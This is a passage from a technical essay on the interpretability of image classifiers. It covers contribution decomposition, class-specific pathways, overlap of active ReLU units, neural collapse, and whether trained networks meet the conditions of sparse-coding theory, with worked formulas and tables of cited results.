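*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) compared activations and contributions across 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In ResNet-50, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were at every depth examined. Two photographs could therefore share many active channels but few that matter for the prediction, or the reverse.

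But a contribution near zero doesn't prove that a unit is inactive. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit in an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units. Images of the digit 3 activated the unit, but it contributed almost nothing to the output for 3. The unit connects to that output through 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths. Many had sizeable effects, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled. A method that ranks units by net contribution would leave this unit out of the pathway, even though it sends strong signals to the layers above.

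### Subnetworks for whole classes

Wang, Hu and Su (2019) later took up Yu and colleagues' aim of finding the part of a network that serves one class. In *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, they fitted one set of gates to a whole class, using 1,000 images of it and as many images of other classes. Classes with related meanings got similar subnetworks. Using the subnetwork instead of the full network to locate objects in photographs reduced the error in 16 of 18 combinations of network and method. The gates are useful, but one set per class can't measure how much individual images vary.

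A subnetwork that can do a task is not necessarily the one the network relies on. One way to check is to remove it and test the rest of the network. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained masks that keep or delete individual weights without rescaling them. In one experiment, a feedforward network learned to add two separate pairs of numbers. With only the weights selected for the first pair, the network was right 100% of the time on that pair and 1% of the time on the second. With those weights deleted and all others restored, accuracy was 20% on the first pair and 94% on the second. The selected weights were sufficient for the first task, largely necessary for it, and hardly needed for the second.

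The same experiment shows that low overlap doesn't imply different computations. Both tasks were the same kind of addition, yet the network used mostly separate weights for them. Csordás and colleagues found that how much tasks shared weights depended more on whether they had the same input and output units than on whether they required the same operation.

In convolutional image classifiers, removing certain weights sharply reduced accuracy on a single class. Melander and colleagues found a similar effect for channels. They used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contribute together, and matched each group to its most closely associated class. Deleting the 2% of channels most important for black widow spiders greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left other classes largely unaffected. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, groups based on contributions allowed more selective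 deletion than groups based on activations. Because this test measures damage to the original network and uses other classes as a control, it is better evidence for class-specific pathways than similarity between gates.

Images of the same class may rely on the same unit but activate it through different pathways. In *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) pruned networks to preserve the activations of a single hidden feature. The subnetworks that preserved these activations for particular images were smaller than those that did so for images in general, and several of the smaller ones could combine to produce one feature that responds to unrelated things.

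### What a valid pathway test needs

Pruning should not be able to activate units that were off, and the simplest way to prevent this is to hold those units at zero throughout. In the four-unit network, D then stays at zero, so removing B reduces the output to zero and pruning has to keep B and C.

The selected units should then pass two tests in the original network, one that keeps only those units and one that removes them. The controls should be sets of the same size from the same layers, some chosen at random from the active units and some made up of the most active ones. Ideally, each test should be run twice, with the missing units set first to zero and then to their average values, since later layers may not work properly when given zeros they never received in training.

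Measuring overlap within a class requires a separate pathway for each image, rather than a union or a class average, and all the pathways should be selected using the same output. An experimenter could score units by their effect on the cat output for every image, whether of a cat or a lorry. If the pathways of two cats still overlapped more than those of a cat and a lorry, the choice of output could not explain the difference. Repeating the comparison with the lorry output would show whether cats overlap only in the units that help to identify them as cats. Repeating it on an untrained copy of the network would show how much overlap comes from the selection method and the similarity of the pictures.

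For methods that fit gates, the experimenter should also fit the same image several times from different starting values. If two fits for one photograph have a Jaccard index of only 0.6, an index of 0.5 between two photographs of cats is close to the highest value we can expect from the method.

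## Whether the overlap comes from labels or from shared parts of the input

Sparse coding describes single inputs rather than classes, so it predicts that two pictures of cats will share active units only if the pictures share atoms, such as a pointed ear or a patch of fur. To explain overlap within a class, it must also assume that members of the class share atoms. This is plausible for cats but less so for a class such as toys, whose members may have no visible part in common. Two other explanations don't need this assumption. Pictures of cats may resemble each other more than they resemble pictures of lorries, so that even random weights would give them similar active sets. Alternatively, training may drive inputs with the same label towards the same units, whatever the inputs look like.

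### Overlap in a layer with random weights

Suppose a layer has no biases and its weight vectors point in random directions, with every direction equally likely. The expected overlap between two inputs then depends only on the angle t between them:

1. Only the part of a weight vector that lies in the plane of the two inputs affects their z values. Its direction is equally likely to be anywhere on a full circle, an angle of 2π.
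2. Each input turns the unit on if this direction falls within the half-circle centred on that input, an angle of π.
3. The two half-circles are offset by t. They have an angle of π − t in common and together cover π + t.

In a wide layer, the Jaccard index is therefore close to

(π − t)/(π + t)

For deeper layers we also need the angle between the outputs. If two inputs to a wide random layer are at angle t, their outputs are at an angle t′ with

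cos t′ = (sin t + (π − t) cos t)/π

Inputs at right angles produce outputs only 71 degrees apart, because ReLU outputs are never negative. Applying both formulas repeatedly gives the overlap in the first three layers of an untrained network:

| Angle between inputs | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 90° | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

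Overlap rises with depth for every pair, but it rises most for dissimilar inputs, so the gap between the top and bottom rows shrinks from 0.38 to 0.24. This is consistent with the untrained network of Srivastava and colleagues, which showed some class structure in its first layer and none in its penultimate layer. If the gap between same-class and different-class pairs widens with depth in a trained network, random weights cannot explain the widening.

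Similar inputs could still account for a large contrast in a single layer. They would produce LeNet-5's indices of 0.79 and 0.38 if the angles between digit images were about 21 and 81 degrees. This conversion is rough because LeNet-5 is convolutional and its density is well below one half.

Preprocessing changes this baseline. Raw pixel values are never negative, so two raw images are at most 90 degrees apart and overlap by at least 0.33 in the first layer. Subtracting the average image from each one, a common first step, can put unrelated images more than 90 degrees apart and lower their overlap. An untrained control therefore needs the same preprocessing as the trained network.

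### Equal similarity, different parts

Two pictures can share a part without being similar overall. Suppose p, q and r are patterns of length 1 at right angles to one another, and each picture is a weighted sum of two of them. Suppose also that a part-detecting layer has one unit per pattern and a threshold of 0.5.

| Pair of pictures | Angle | Overlap, random layer | Overlap, part detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
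| 3p + q and p + 3q | 53° | 0.54 | 1 |
| 2.45p + 2q and 2.45p + 2r | 53° | 0.54 | 0.33 |

The pictures in the first pair contain the same parts in different proportions, while those in the second pair share only one part. Because the angle is the same in both pairs, a random layer produces the same overlap for each, whereas part detectors produce different overlaps. An experiment can therefore distinguish the two explanations by holding the angle fixed and changing the parts.

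If the overlap comes from shared parts of the input, active sets should also overlap across classes. For example, cats and dogs should share units for fur. A class with several typical layouts should also have several typical active sets.

### Neural collapse and separate active sets

Labels alone can produce overlap through neural collapse. Vardan Papyan, one of the developers of the layered sparse-coding theory, described it with X. Y. Han and David Donoho in 2020. It appears late in training, when a classifier already labels every training image correctly but the loss is still falling. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) lists its four properties. The features, meaning the outputs of the last hidden layer, gather around the mean of their class. The class means, measured from their overall average, have equal lengths and equal angles between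 them and are as far apart as possible, an arrangement called a simplex. The output weights for each class line up with its mean. The network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

If all features of a class coincide exactly, they have the same active set, and the overlap within the class is 1. The overlap between classes depends on where the class means lie.

If the mean features of two classes are at right angles, their inner product is zero. This inner product is the sum over units of (mean output for class A) × (mean output for class B), and ReLU outputs are never negative, so every term must be zero. Each unit therefore has a mean of zero for at least one of the classes. A non-negative output with a mean of zero is zero for every member of the class, so no unit is active for members of both classes. This holds even if each class's features have not yet gathered at a single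 point.

This argument does not apply to every network with neural collapse. Here are two possible sets of class means in a layer of three units:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Units shared by two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal means | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | None |
| The same means plus 1 | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | All three |

Subtracting the overall average leaves the same three vectors in both rows, 120 degrees apart. The usual test for neural collapse includes this subtraction, so a network can pass it whether its active sets are disjoint or identical. Distinguishing the two cases requires the means before subtraction.

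Two classes can have nearly orthogonal mean outputs and still activate the same units. Suppose fifty units output 1 for class A and 0.01 for class B, and another fifty do the reverse. The cosine between the class means is only 0.02, but all hundred units are active for both classes.

### When the class means become orthogonal

Most proofs of neural collapse use a model that omits the inputs and earlier layers and treats the features as free variables. The proofs then show which features and output weights minimise the loss, usually with a penalty on large values. Any structure in the solution must therefore come from the labels, the loss and the penalties.

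Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, solved this model for squared error. The class means are orthogonal if the output layer has no bias, and they form a simplex centred on zero if it has an unpenalized bias. Massion and colleagues connect the two cases by showing that, as the penalty on the bias grows past a threshold, the simplex gradually shifts away from zero and approaches an orthogonal arrangement.

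Those features can be negative. ReLU outputs cannot form a simplex centred on zero, because non-negative numbers average to zero only if they are all zero. When Tirer and Bruna added another layer with a ReLU to the bias-free model, the means were again orthogonal. Their proof assumes a technical condition, which held in all their numerical experiments.

Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* that under cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use, non-negative features have orthogonal class means at every global minimum. The result allows classes of different sizes but requires at least as many features as classes. If a class has too few examples relative to the penalties, its mean is zero, so none of its members activates any unit in the layer. In experiments with a six-layer fully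 connected network, VGG11 and ResNet18, all trained on imbalanced image datasets, the features moved close to the predicted arrangement.

*Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss* (Kini, Vakilian and colleagues, 2023) obtained the same result for a loss that rewards similar features for images with the same label and dissimilar features for images with different labels. The features have length 1, so with a ReLU every inner product lies between 0 and 1. The loss is lowest when the inner products are 1 within a class and 0 between classes. ResNets trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet approached this arrangement. Without the ReLU, the features in theory form a simplex when classes are of equal size. The ReLU did not reduce accuracy, which on balanced CIFAR-100 was 72.3% with it and 72.2% without.

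Collapse can also occur in layers before the last. *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (2023) adds any number of ReLU layers after the free features and proves that collapse is still optimal.

These results support the label explanation, but the optimum of a model without inputs may differ from what training finds in a real network. The experiments also measure angles between class means instead of counting active units.

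In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) address the first reservation by following the training of a network with real inputs and one hidden layer. Training starts from very small weights and proceeds in infinitely small steps. Early on, each unit's weight vector turns either towards the average input of one class or into a region where no training input activates the unit. From then on, each unit that still activates does so for every training input of one class and no others. The overlap in active units is therefore 1 within classes and 0 between them.

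The proof assumes that any two inputs with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have a negative one, so labels already match similarity before training. If inputs were 60 degrees apart within a class and 120 degrees apart between two classes, a random layer would already give overlaps of 0.5 and 0.2. Training would then raise the first to 1 and lower the second to 0. The theorem doesn't cover labels that don't follow similarity, and for more than two classes it also needs stricter conditions on the data and the starting weights.

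Min and colleagues found that MNIST images of the digits 0, 1 and 2 roughly satisfied the main assumption once they had subtracted the average digit. After training, three directions described the hidden features with an error of about 0.2%, compared with 61% for the raw pixels.

When labels are assigned at random, images that share a label are no more alike than any others. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites a random-label experiment in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) as support for the idea that collapse can occur regardless of the inputs. This favours the label explanation for the last layer on training images. Yang and colleagues also cite conflicting findings on whether collapse extends to new images.

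### Class-coding units in ReLU networks

The angles between class means don't determine how many units carry the class information, since one unit per class and half the layer per class can give the same angles. In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) asked which arrangement is typical. They define a unit's code as the set of classes that activate it.

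They consider all weight settings that fit the training data, rather than a single training run, and give smaller weights a higher probability. They then calculate what a typical setting looks like in a very wide network with a similarly large training set. The network's output is the sum of (output weight × activation) over its N hidden units, divided by N. Dividing by N forces the hidden units to adapt to the task, whereas the more common √N would let the network rely mostly on random features.

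Their toy task removes both shared parts and similarity. All inputs are at right angles to each other, and the labels are random. Half the inputs belong to one class and a quarter to each of two others. With 500 hidden units and 500 training inputs, the code depended strongly on the activation function:

| Activation function | Typical code |
|---|---|
| None (linear units) | Every unit responds to every class, with different strengths |
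| Sigmoid | Large groups of units share a code, such as on for classes 0 and 1 and off for class 2 |
| ReLU | Three units respond to one class each, and the other 497 carry almost no class information |

The difference between ReLUs and sigmoids comes from how much a single unit can contribute to the output. If a ReLU unit's activation and output weight are both about 22, it adds 22 × 22/500, or roughly 1, which is enough to signal a class. A sigmoid unit's activation cannot exceed 1, so it would need an output weight of about 500 to add the same amount. The preference for small weights makes such a large weight extremely unlikely, so many sigmoid units have to contribute.

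In the sigmoid network, the target values also affected which classes shared units. When the target for a wrong class was 0.1, some units coded for single classes and others for pairs. When it was 0.5, no units coded for single classes. Two classes can therefore share units because of how the labels are encoded, even if their inputs have no parts in common.

The ReLU result suggests that class-specific units come from the labels, since nothing else distinguishes the classes. But it does not predict that inputs of the same class share many more active units than inputs of different classes. If the other 497 units behave like a random layer, two inputs share about 124 active units, and 373 are active for at least one input. With the three class-coding units included, the overlap index is 0.335 for two inputs of the same class and 0.332 for two inputs of different classes. The difference is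 small because the index counts every active unit equally, whereas the large outputs of the three units dominate a comparison of activations.

Min and colleagues' theorem and this theory both concern ReLU networks trained on labels, but they make different assumptions about the weights and the training. The theorem gives complete separation, while this theory gives almost none. Label training can therefore produce strong class-specific overlap, but it does not have to.

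Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call this ReLU code sparse because only a few units in the layer code for the task. The other units can still be active, so density need not be low.

On the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, a network with 100 hidden units again had three class-coding units, which also responded to the right digits in 100 test images. Images of the same digit do share parts and resemble each other, so this result fits all three explanations. With two hidden layers, the toy task produced three such units in each layer, and the other units in the second layer also carried weak class information.

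The ReLU theory covers only one hidden layer. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky suggest that others had not reported these codes because it is not common practice to penalise large output weights more strongly as the training set grows, as their method does. The codes also appeared when they trained without the noise that their sampling method adds, so the penalty seems to be crucial.

### Classes that survive merged labels

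If labels completely determined the features, two kinds of object with the same label would become indistinguishable. Yang and colleagues tested this by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and training a ResNet-18 on the five new labels. Neural collapse occurred for the five merged classes by the usual measures.

Features within each merged class still differed slightly according to the original class. Yang and colleagues reduced the features of each merged class to two dimensions and divided them into two clusters without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the full features to predict which of the ten clusters each image belonged to. It identified the original class of over 93% of test images, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. They matched clusters to original classes in the way that gave the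 highest accuracy, which makes little difference with so few clusters. The differences within merged classes were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

Early in training, the features formed ten clusters that followed the original classes, and they gathered into five only later. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues split each class at random into two, giving 20 labels. The features again formed ten clusters at first, and traces of those clusters remained at the end.

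These results show that input structure affects the features beyond what the labels require, but they do not distinguish the effect of shared parts from that of overall similarity. Two aeroplanes share wings and tails, but they are also more alike overall than an aeroplane and a dog.

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, arranged in 20 groups of related classes. When Yang and colleagues trained with these groups as labels, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also stayed mixed. When the groups were random, the classes within them separated much more clearly. Similarity and shared parts both predict this pattern, since related classes tend to be similar and to share parts.

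Yang and colleagues also proved a version of the result for artificial data. The inputs came from four well-separated clusters, two for each of two labels, and the network had one hidden layer. After training, the hidden features of inputs from the same cluster were much closer together than those of inputs from different clusters with the same label. The cluster centres were at right angles to each other, so similarity within a cluster was enough to produce the effect. The network used a smooth variant of the ReLU that can also give negative outputs, so the proof doesn't apply directly to active sets.

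In all these experiments, Yang and colleagues measured distances between features and did not count active units, so aeroplanes and dogs could have the same active units and differ only in the sizes of those units' outputs. The fine structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG. Wang and colleagues did find clusters within classes in VGG-16, but they used gates from all its convolutional layers instead of features from the last hidden layer.

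### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test would start with four identical copies of a ReLU classifier for CIFAR-10. One would stay untrained, and the others would be trained on the true labels, shuffled labels, and Yang and colleagues' five merged labels, respectively. The experimenter would then count shared active units in every layer.

Each comparison should use pairs of pictures that are equally similar to the network before training. Angles between pixels are a poor guide, because moving an object a few pixels can change the angle a great deal while the same channels respond. Overlap in the untrained copy is a better measure, since it takes the architecture into account. For pairs with equal overlap there, the explanations predict the following:

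| Trained copy and comparison | Similarity alone | Labels alone | Shared parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels: same label or different label | Equal | Same label higher | Equal |
| Merged labels: aeroplane and dog, or aeroplane and frog | Equal | Aeroplane and dog higher | Equal, if they share equally few parts |
| Merged labels: two aeroplanes, or aeroplane and dog | Equal | Equal | Two aeroplanes higher |

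The shuffled-label comparison has to use training images, because the network has learned no shuffled labels for new images. The other comparisons should use both training and test images. The copy with true labels shows how large the effects are in ordinary training.

The last comparison in the table has a weakness. Training could exaggerate small similarities between aeroplanes that the untrained copy barely registers, without any unit detecting a wing. To rule this out, the experimenter needs artificial pictures with known parts. Class A could consist of pictures with part 1 or part 2, and class B of pictures with part 3 or part 4. Each picture would also contain one of parts 5 to 8, which are equally common in both classes. This gives four kinds of pair:

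| | Share a part | Share no part |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | Both contain part 1 | One contains part 1, the other part 2 |
| Different labels | Both contain part 5 | No part in common |

Labels would raise the overlap in the top row, and shared parts would raise it in the left column. The shared part should be faint, so that pictures with it are only slightly more similar than pictures without it. For example, if each picture combines a shared part with weight 1 and its own part with weight 3, and all the parts are orthogonal, two pictures with the same shared part are 84 degrees apart, compared with 90 degrees for two pictures with no common part.

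Parts 5 to 8 don't help predict the label, so the network might discard them. Pairs with different labels would then show no effect of shared parts even if the units detect parts 1 to 4, and the top row would be the better test. The answer may also change with depth. Tirer and Bruna note that the geometric structure of collapse appears only in the deepest features of well-trained networks, so labels should affect the overlap most there, while the overlap in earlier layers may still depend on the content of the picture.

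## Whether trained networks meet the conditions of sparse-coding theory

Sparse-coding theory guarantees that thresholding finds the correct set of active atoms only if few atoms are active and no two atoms are too similar. Anyone with a trained network can check both conditions.

### What a given coherence allows

The condition k < ½(1 + 1/μ) guarantees uniqueness for codes with up to five atoms when the coherence μ is 0.1, but only one atom when μ is 0.5. One pair of atoms with an inner product of 1/3 (an angle of about 70 degrees) is enough to limit the guarantee to one atom.

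In a convolutional layer, k counts the non-zero weights that can affect a single patch of the input. Suppose a first layer has 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels for colour images, with a copy of each filter at every position. Copies at 5 × 5 = 25 positions overlap a given 3 by 3 patch, so 25 × 64 = 1,600 weights can affect it. The condition limits how many of those are non-zero.

Geometry alone puts a floor under the coherence of this layer. The Welch bound, which Murdock, Cazenavette and Lucey (2021) use in *Reframing Neural Networks* to compare network designs, says that n atoms in d dimensions have

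μ ≥ √((n/d − 1)/(n − 1))

Each filter has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 entries. For 64 filters in 27 dimensions, μ is at least 0.147, so the uniqueness guarantee covers at most three non-zero weights out of the 1,600. The thresholding guarantee is stricter, and covers at most two if the weakest part in a patch is half as strong as the strongest.

An image of 30 by 30 pixels divides into 36 windows of 5 by 5. The local rule therefore permits up to 108 non-zero weights in the whole image, whereas a global count would permit three. But 108 weights is still a density below 0.2%, far lower than anyone has reported for an image classifier without special measures to make it sparse.

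Deeper layers are less constrained. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has no more atoms than dimensions, so all its atoms, including shifted copies, could be orthogonal. Whether training brings them close to orthogonal has to be measured.

### Coherence in trained layers

Natural images tend to raise coherence. *Rethinking the CSC Model for Natural Images* (2019) points out that a sparse code for smooth regions needs smooth filters, and a smooth filter resembles its own shifted copies. A constant 3 by 3 filter shares six of its nine pixels with a copy one pixel away, so their inner product is 0.67. The guarantee then holds only if each 5 by 5 window contains at most one atom. One atom covers nine of the 25 pixels, so most of the image would have to stay blank. Some methods avoid this conflict by modelling only the textured part of an image.

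Dictionaries can be designed to have low coherence. Sulam and colleagues note that multi-layer dictionaries built from wavelets (localised wave patterns) reach a coherence of about 0.001, which would allow 500 non-zero weights per neighbourhood. However, these dictionaries were not trained for classification.

For networks trained on labels, Murdock and his co-authors report that good performance often comes with "relatively high mutual coherence and low sparsity", and they conclude that the layer-by-layer theory does not apply to the models people use. They give no figures for either property. In *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey (2020) plot coherence for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and find it lower in those with skip connections. But their measure treats all the layers as one large dictionary, and the networks contain feedback loops, so the result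 gives little information about the individual layers of an ordinary classifier.

High coherence would not refute the theory, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Coherence is also a maximum over all pairs of filters, so two nearly identical filters can void the guarantee for a layer whose other 62 filters are orthogonal. In *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018) compared the guarantees with performance on artificial signals, each made from four atoms with weights between 1 and 2. With 40 atoms in 100 dimensions, the classifiers tolerated more noise than the bounds guaranteed. With 150 atoms, the guarantee for thresholding no longer applied. It required a coherence below 0.071, and no dictionary of that size can go below 0.058 (the Welch bound), so only a dictionary close to that minimum would have qualified.

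### Typical cases instead of worst cases

The worst-case theory assumes that interference always adds up. Suppose an input is the sum of k atoms, each with weight 1 and an inner product of μ or −μ with an unused atom. If all the signs agree, the total interference with the unused atom has magnitude kμ. If the signs are random, most of the interference cancels and the magnitude is typically about μ√k. For 100 atoms and a coherence μ of 0.01, that is about 0.1 instead of 1.

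In *Towards an understanding of CNNs*, Murray and Tanner (2018) turn this into a guarantee for deep networks. Write s and L for the smallest and largest weights in the code, and put a cut-off at s/2. A unit can end up on the wrong side only if its interference exceeds s/2. With random signs, the probability of that is at most

2 exp(−s²/(8L²μ²k))

Adding this up over all N units in the layer, and asking for a total failure probability of at most δ, gives the noise-free condition

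k ≤ (s/L)² / (8μ² ln(2N/δ))

The permitted number of active units now grows with 1/μ² instead of 1/μ. The table compares the two guarantees for a layer of 1,000 units with equal weights and a failure probability of 10%.

| Coherence | Active units allowed, worst case | Active units allowed, random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 126 |

The new condition allows more active units than the older one only when the coherence is below about 0.025. By the Welch bound, a fully connected layer of 1,000 units can't get that low unless it has more than 600 inputs. Murray and Tanner give typical sizes for image layers as patches of up to 7 by 7 pixels, with about twice as many filters as pixels. At those sizes the coherence is at least 0.10, and their formula doesn't guarantee recovery of even one active unit on an image of 1,000 pixels. The result improves how the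 limit scales, but its constants are too weak to help with the layers they describe.

The proof also assumes that the dictionaries are known and that every atom has an independent random sign, which Murray and Tanner describe as mainly a device for the analysis. Their algorithm is given the number of non-zero weights and keeps that many of the correlations largest in absolute value. A ReLU layer instead has fixed biases, and the number of active units varies from input to input.

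The random signs seem to me the hardest assumption to transfer to a trained network, so it deserves a closer look.

ReLU outputs are never negative, so interference between atoms can cancel only if their inner products have different signs. If the units for fur, ears and whiskers tend to be active together and have similar weights, their interference adds up much as in the worst case.

### Weights trained on labels

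All these guarantees take the dictionary as given, while a classifier learns its weights from labels. Romano and colleagues faced this problem when planning their tests on real images. Testing the theorems properly would have required two algorithms that share one set of dictionaries. Training the dictionaries to reconstruct images would have produced poor classifiers, and training them to classify would have given each algorithm a different set. Romano and colleagues trained them to classify and say that the guarantees therefore don't fully apply to their networks.

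*Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) compares the two kinds of training. A ReLU layer of 784 units, trained to classify digits, reached 97.7% accuracy on validation images. Distorting an image changed this layer's activations less than replacing it with another image did, which was not true of sparse codes of the same size. Ignoring distortions helps a classifier, but a code used to reconstruct the image has to preserve them. The two representations had separately trained weights, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the ReLU layer computes a sparse code over a different dictionary.

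### Normalisation, pooling and skip connections

Batch normalisation is the easiest of the usual extra components to fit into the theory. After training, it replaces z with g(z − m)/s + b, where m and s are fixed numbers and g and b are learned. This is still a weighted sum plus a bias, so one can fold the normalisation into the weights and check whether the new bias is negative, as the sparse-coding reading requires. Cazenavette and colleagues had to force the bias to be negative during training, and an ordinary network has no such constraint.

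Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring outputs, is harder to fit into the theory. It discards the position of a part, which is needed to reconstruct that part in the right place from a dictionary.

In a residual network, a layer adds the output of an earlier layer to its own z before applying the ReLU, so its units no longer threshold a simple correlation with their atoms. To handle this, Murdock and colleagues treat the whole network as one sparse-coding problem. They stack the codes of all layers into one long vector and the weights into one large matrix, in which skip connections appear as extra blocks. These blocks give the atoms more non-zero entries, so the atoms can be less correlated with one another.

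For each design, they calculated the lowest value of an average version of coherence that any weights could achieve. Designs with lower values tended to have lower validation error on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The calculation uses neither data nor trained weights, so it doesn't show whether training reaches that lowest value. It also leaves out transformers, because their attention layers connect different tokens depending on the input.

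### Replacing the forward pass with a pursuit

If networks work because they approximate a pursuit, a better pursuit might improve them. Romano and colleagues tested this by replacing the thresholding steps with layered basis pursuit, which repeats each step with feedback. They used three convolutional layers on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used seven layers, with feedback in the first three. The networks with and without feedback had the same number of parameters. The researchers then altered the test images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a small, fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's loss. The networks with feedback were more robust to these changes on all three datasets.

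In layered pursuit, errors in one layer carry over to the next, so Cazenavette and colleagues updated all layers together, with feedback from later layers to earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, this method with skip connections outperformed layered pursuit after a few iterations. Without them, it needed more iterations to match layered pursuit, probably because information moves only one layer per iteration.

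The fast gradient sign method is a weak, single-step attack, so these results don't show that the networks would resist a stronger one. Feedback may also make the gradient less informative for an attacker without making the prediction more stable.

Cazenavette and colleagues also measured how well each layer's code reconstructed its input. The error fell at first but rose over the last few iterations. It would have kept falling with a small, fixed step size, but the networks had learned their step sizes from the classification loss. So even networks designed to perform a pursuit moved away from the best reconstruction when that lowered the classification loss.

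Murdock and colleagues found that networks with feedback soon matched the accuracy of their feed-forward counterparts on undisturbed images, for plain, residual and densely connected designs. They take this as a sign that the two have similar capacities. But each network learned its own weights, so equal accuracy doesn't show that an ordinary forward pass approximates the pursuit when both use the same weights.

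### Networks with sparse-coding layers

In *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) brought explicit sparse coding to ImageNet at a practical speed. They replaced the first convolutional layer of a ResNet with a layer designed to find the basis pursuit code of its input, using a learned convolutional dictionary and a penalty λ. They left the rest of the network unchanged and trained it using only labels. Replacing every convolutional layer gave 69.37% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as replacing one.

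*Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) extends the method by learning λ for each layer instead of fixing it at 0.1, with a small added penalty on the size of the codes. All the networks below are versions of ResNet-18, and the last two columns are for training on ImageNet.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Images per second | Memory |
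|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 95.54% | 77.82% | 68.98% | 2,100 | 24.1 GB |
| Dai and colleagues, first layer | 95.20% | 78.31% | 69.47% | 1,800 | 37.6 GB |
| Qin and colleagues, first layer | 96.18% | 79.63% | 71.12% | 1,689 | 39.7 GB |
| Qin and colleagues, all layers | 97.65% | 80.76% | 72.53% | 153 | 88.6 GB |

Sparse coding is clearly compatible with good classification, though the most accurate version trains about 14 times more slowly than the ordinary network. It is less clear whether these layers find the sparse code, because both groups normally stop after two iterations, or one thresholding step and one correction.

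Two iterations may achieve little, as the earlier three-atom dictionary shows. For the input (0.6, 0.8) and a penalty of 0.1, the exact code is atom 3 with a weight of 0.9. With the standard step size of ½ for this dictionary, the weights are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 after one iteration and 0.24, 0.345 and 0.46 after two. All three atoms are still active, and the second iteration has shifted the weights only slightly toward atom 3. A network could learn a dictionary for which two iterations suffice, but we can't tell from its accuracy whether it has. Going from two iterations to eight raised accuracy only slightly, from 69.47% to 69.79% on ImageNet for Dai and colleagues and from 96.18% to 96.93% on CIFAR-10 for Qin and colleagues.

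A more specific test is whether λ grows in proportion to the noise, as it should in theory to keep false atoms off. Dai and colleagues trained on clean images and varied λ afterwards. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, their procedure set λ to 0.49 at the mildest level and 0.94 at the strongest. At the strongest level, accuracy was 23.45% for the ordinary ResNet, 27.92% for the sparse-coding network with its original λ and 48.84% with the adjusted λ. The procedure requires knowing the type of noise but not its strength. Qin and colleagues adjusted λ using 100 unlabeled noisy images, and it again rose with the noise.

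This fits the prediction, but a simpler remedy worked almost as well. Qin and colleagues also left λ unchanged in Dai and colleagues' network and recalculated the batch normalisation statistics on noisy images. Averaged over five levels of Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 50.58% to 64.91%, compared with 65.26% when they adjusted λ. Most of the improvement may therefore come from adapting to the new images in some way, rather than from anything specific to sparse coding. An ordinary ResNet-18 with recalculated statistics would be the natural control.

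The results for adversarial images need even more caution. Under a stronger, multi-step attack, Dai and colleagues' network correctly classified 0.11% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.01% for the ordinary network. Changing λ raised their network's accuracy to 35.18%. But they had designed the attack against the network with its original λ, so an attacker who knew the new value might do much better.

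Qin and colleagues found that the learned λ stayed small early in training, rose as accuracy levelled off and was generally larger in later layers. They interpret this as the network first fitting the task and then discarding redundant information. However, their training loss contains a penalty that a larger λ reduces. Once the classification loss can fall little further, this penalty will tend to push λ up whether or not the inputs are sums of parts.

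### Why a network that can compute sparse codes may not do so

Li, Feng and Zhou (2024) prove in *Convergence Analysis for Deep Sparse Coding via Convolutional Neural Networks* that convolutional networks can approximate the codes of a multi-layer sparse-coding model. They construct such a network for given dictionaries that satisfy a coherence condition, which makes the codes unique.

Papyan and colleagues write basis pursuit as a network that works in rounds, each a linear step followed by a soft threshold. Two ReLUs can compute the soft threshold of a number u, with threshold τ, as max(0, u − τ) − max(0, −u − τ). A ReLU network can therefore carry out these rounds, and a deeper one can run more of them and get closer to the exact code.

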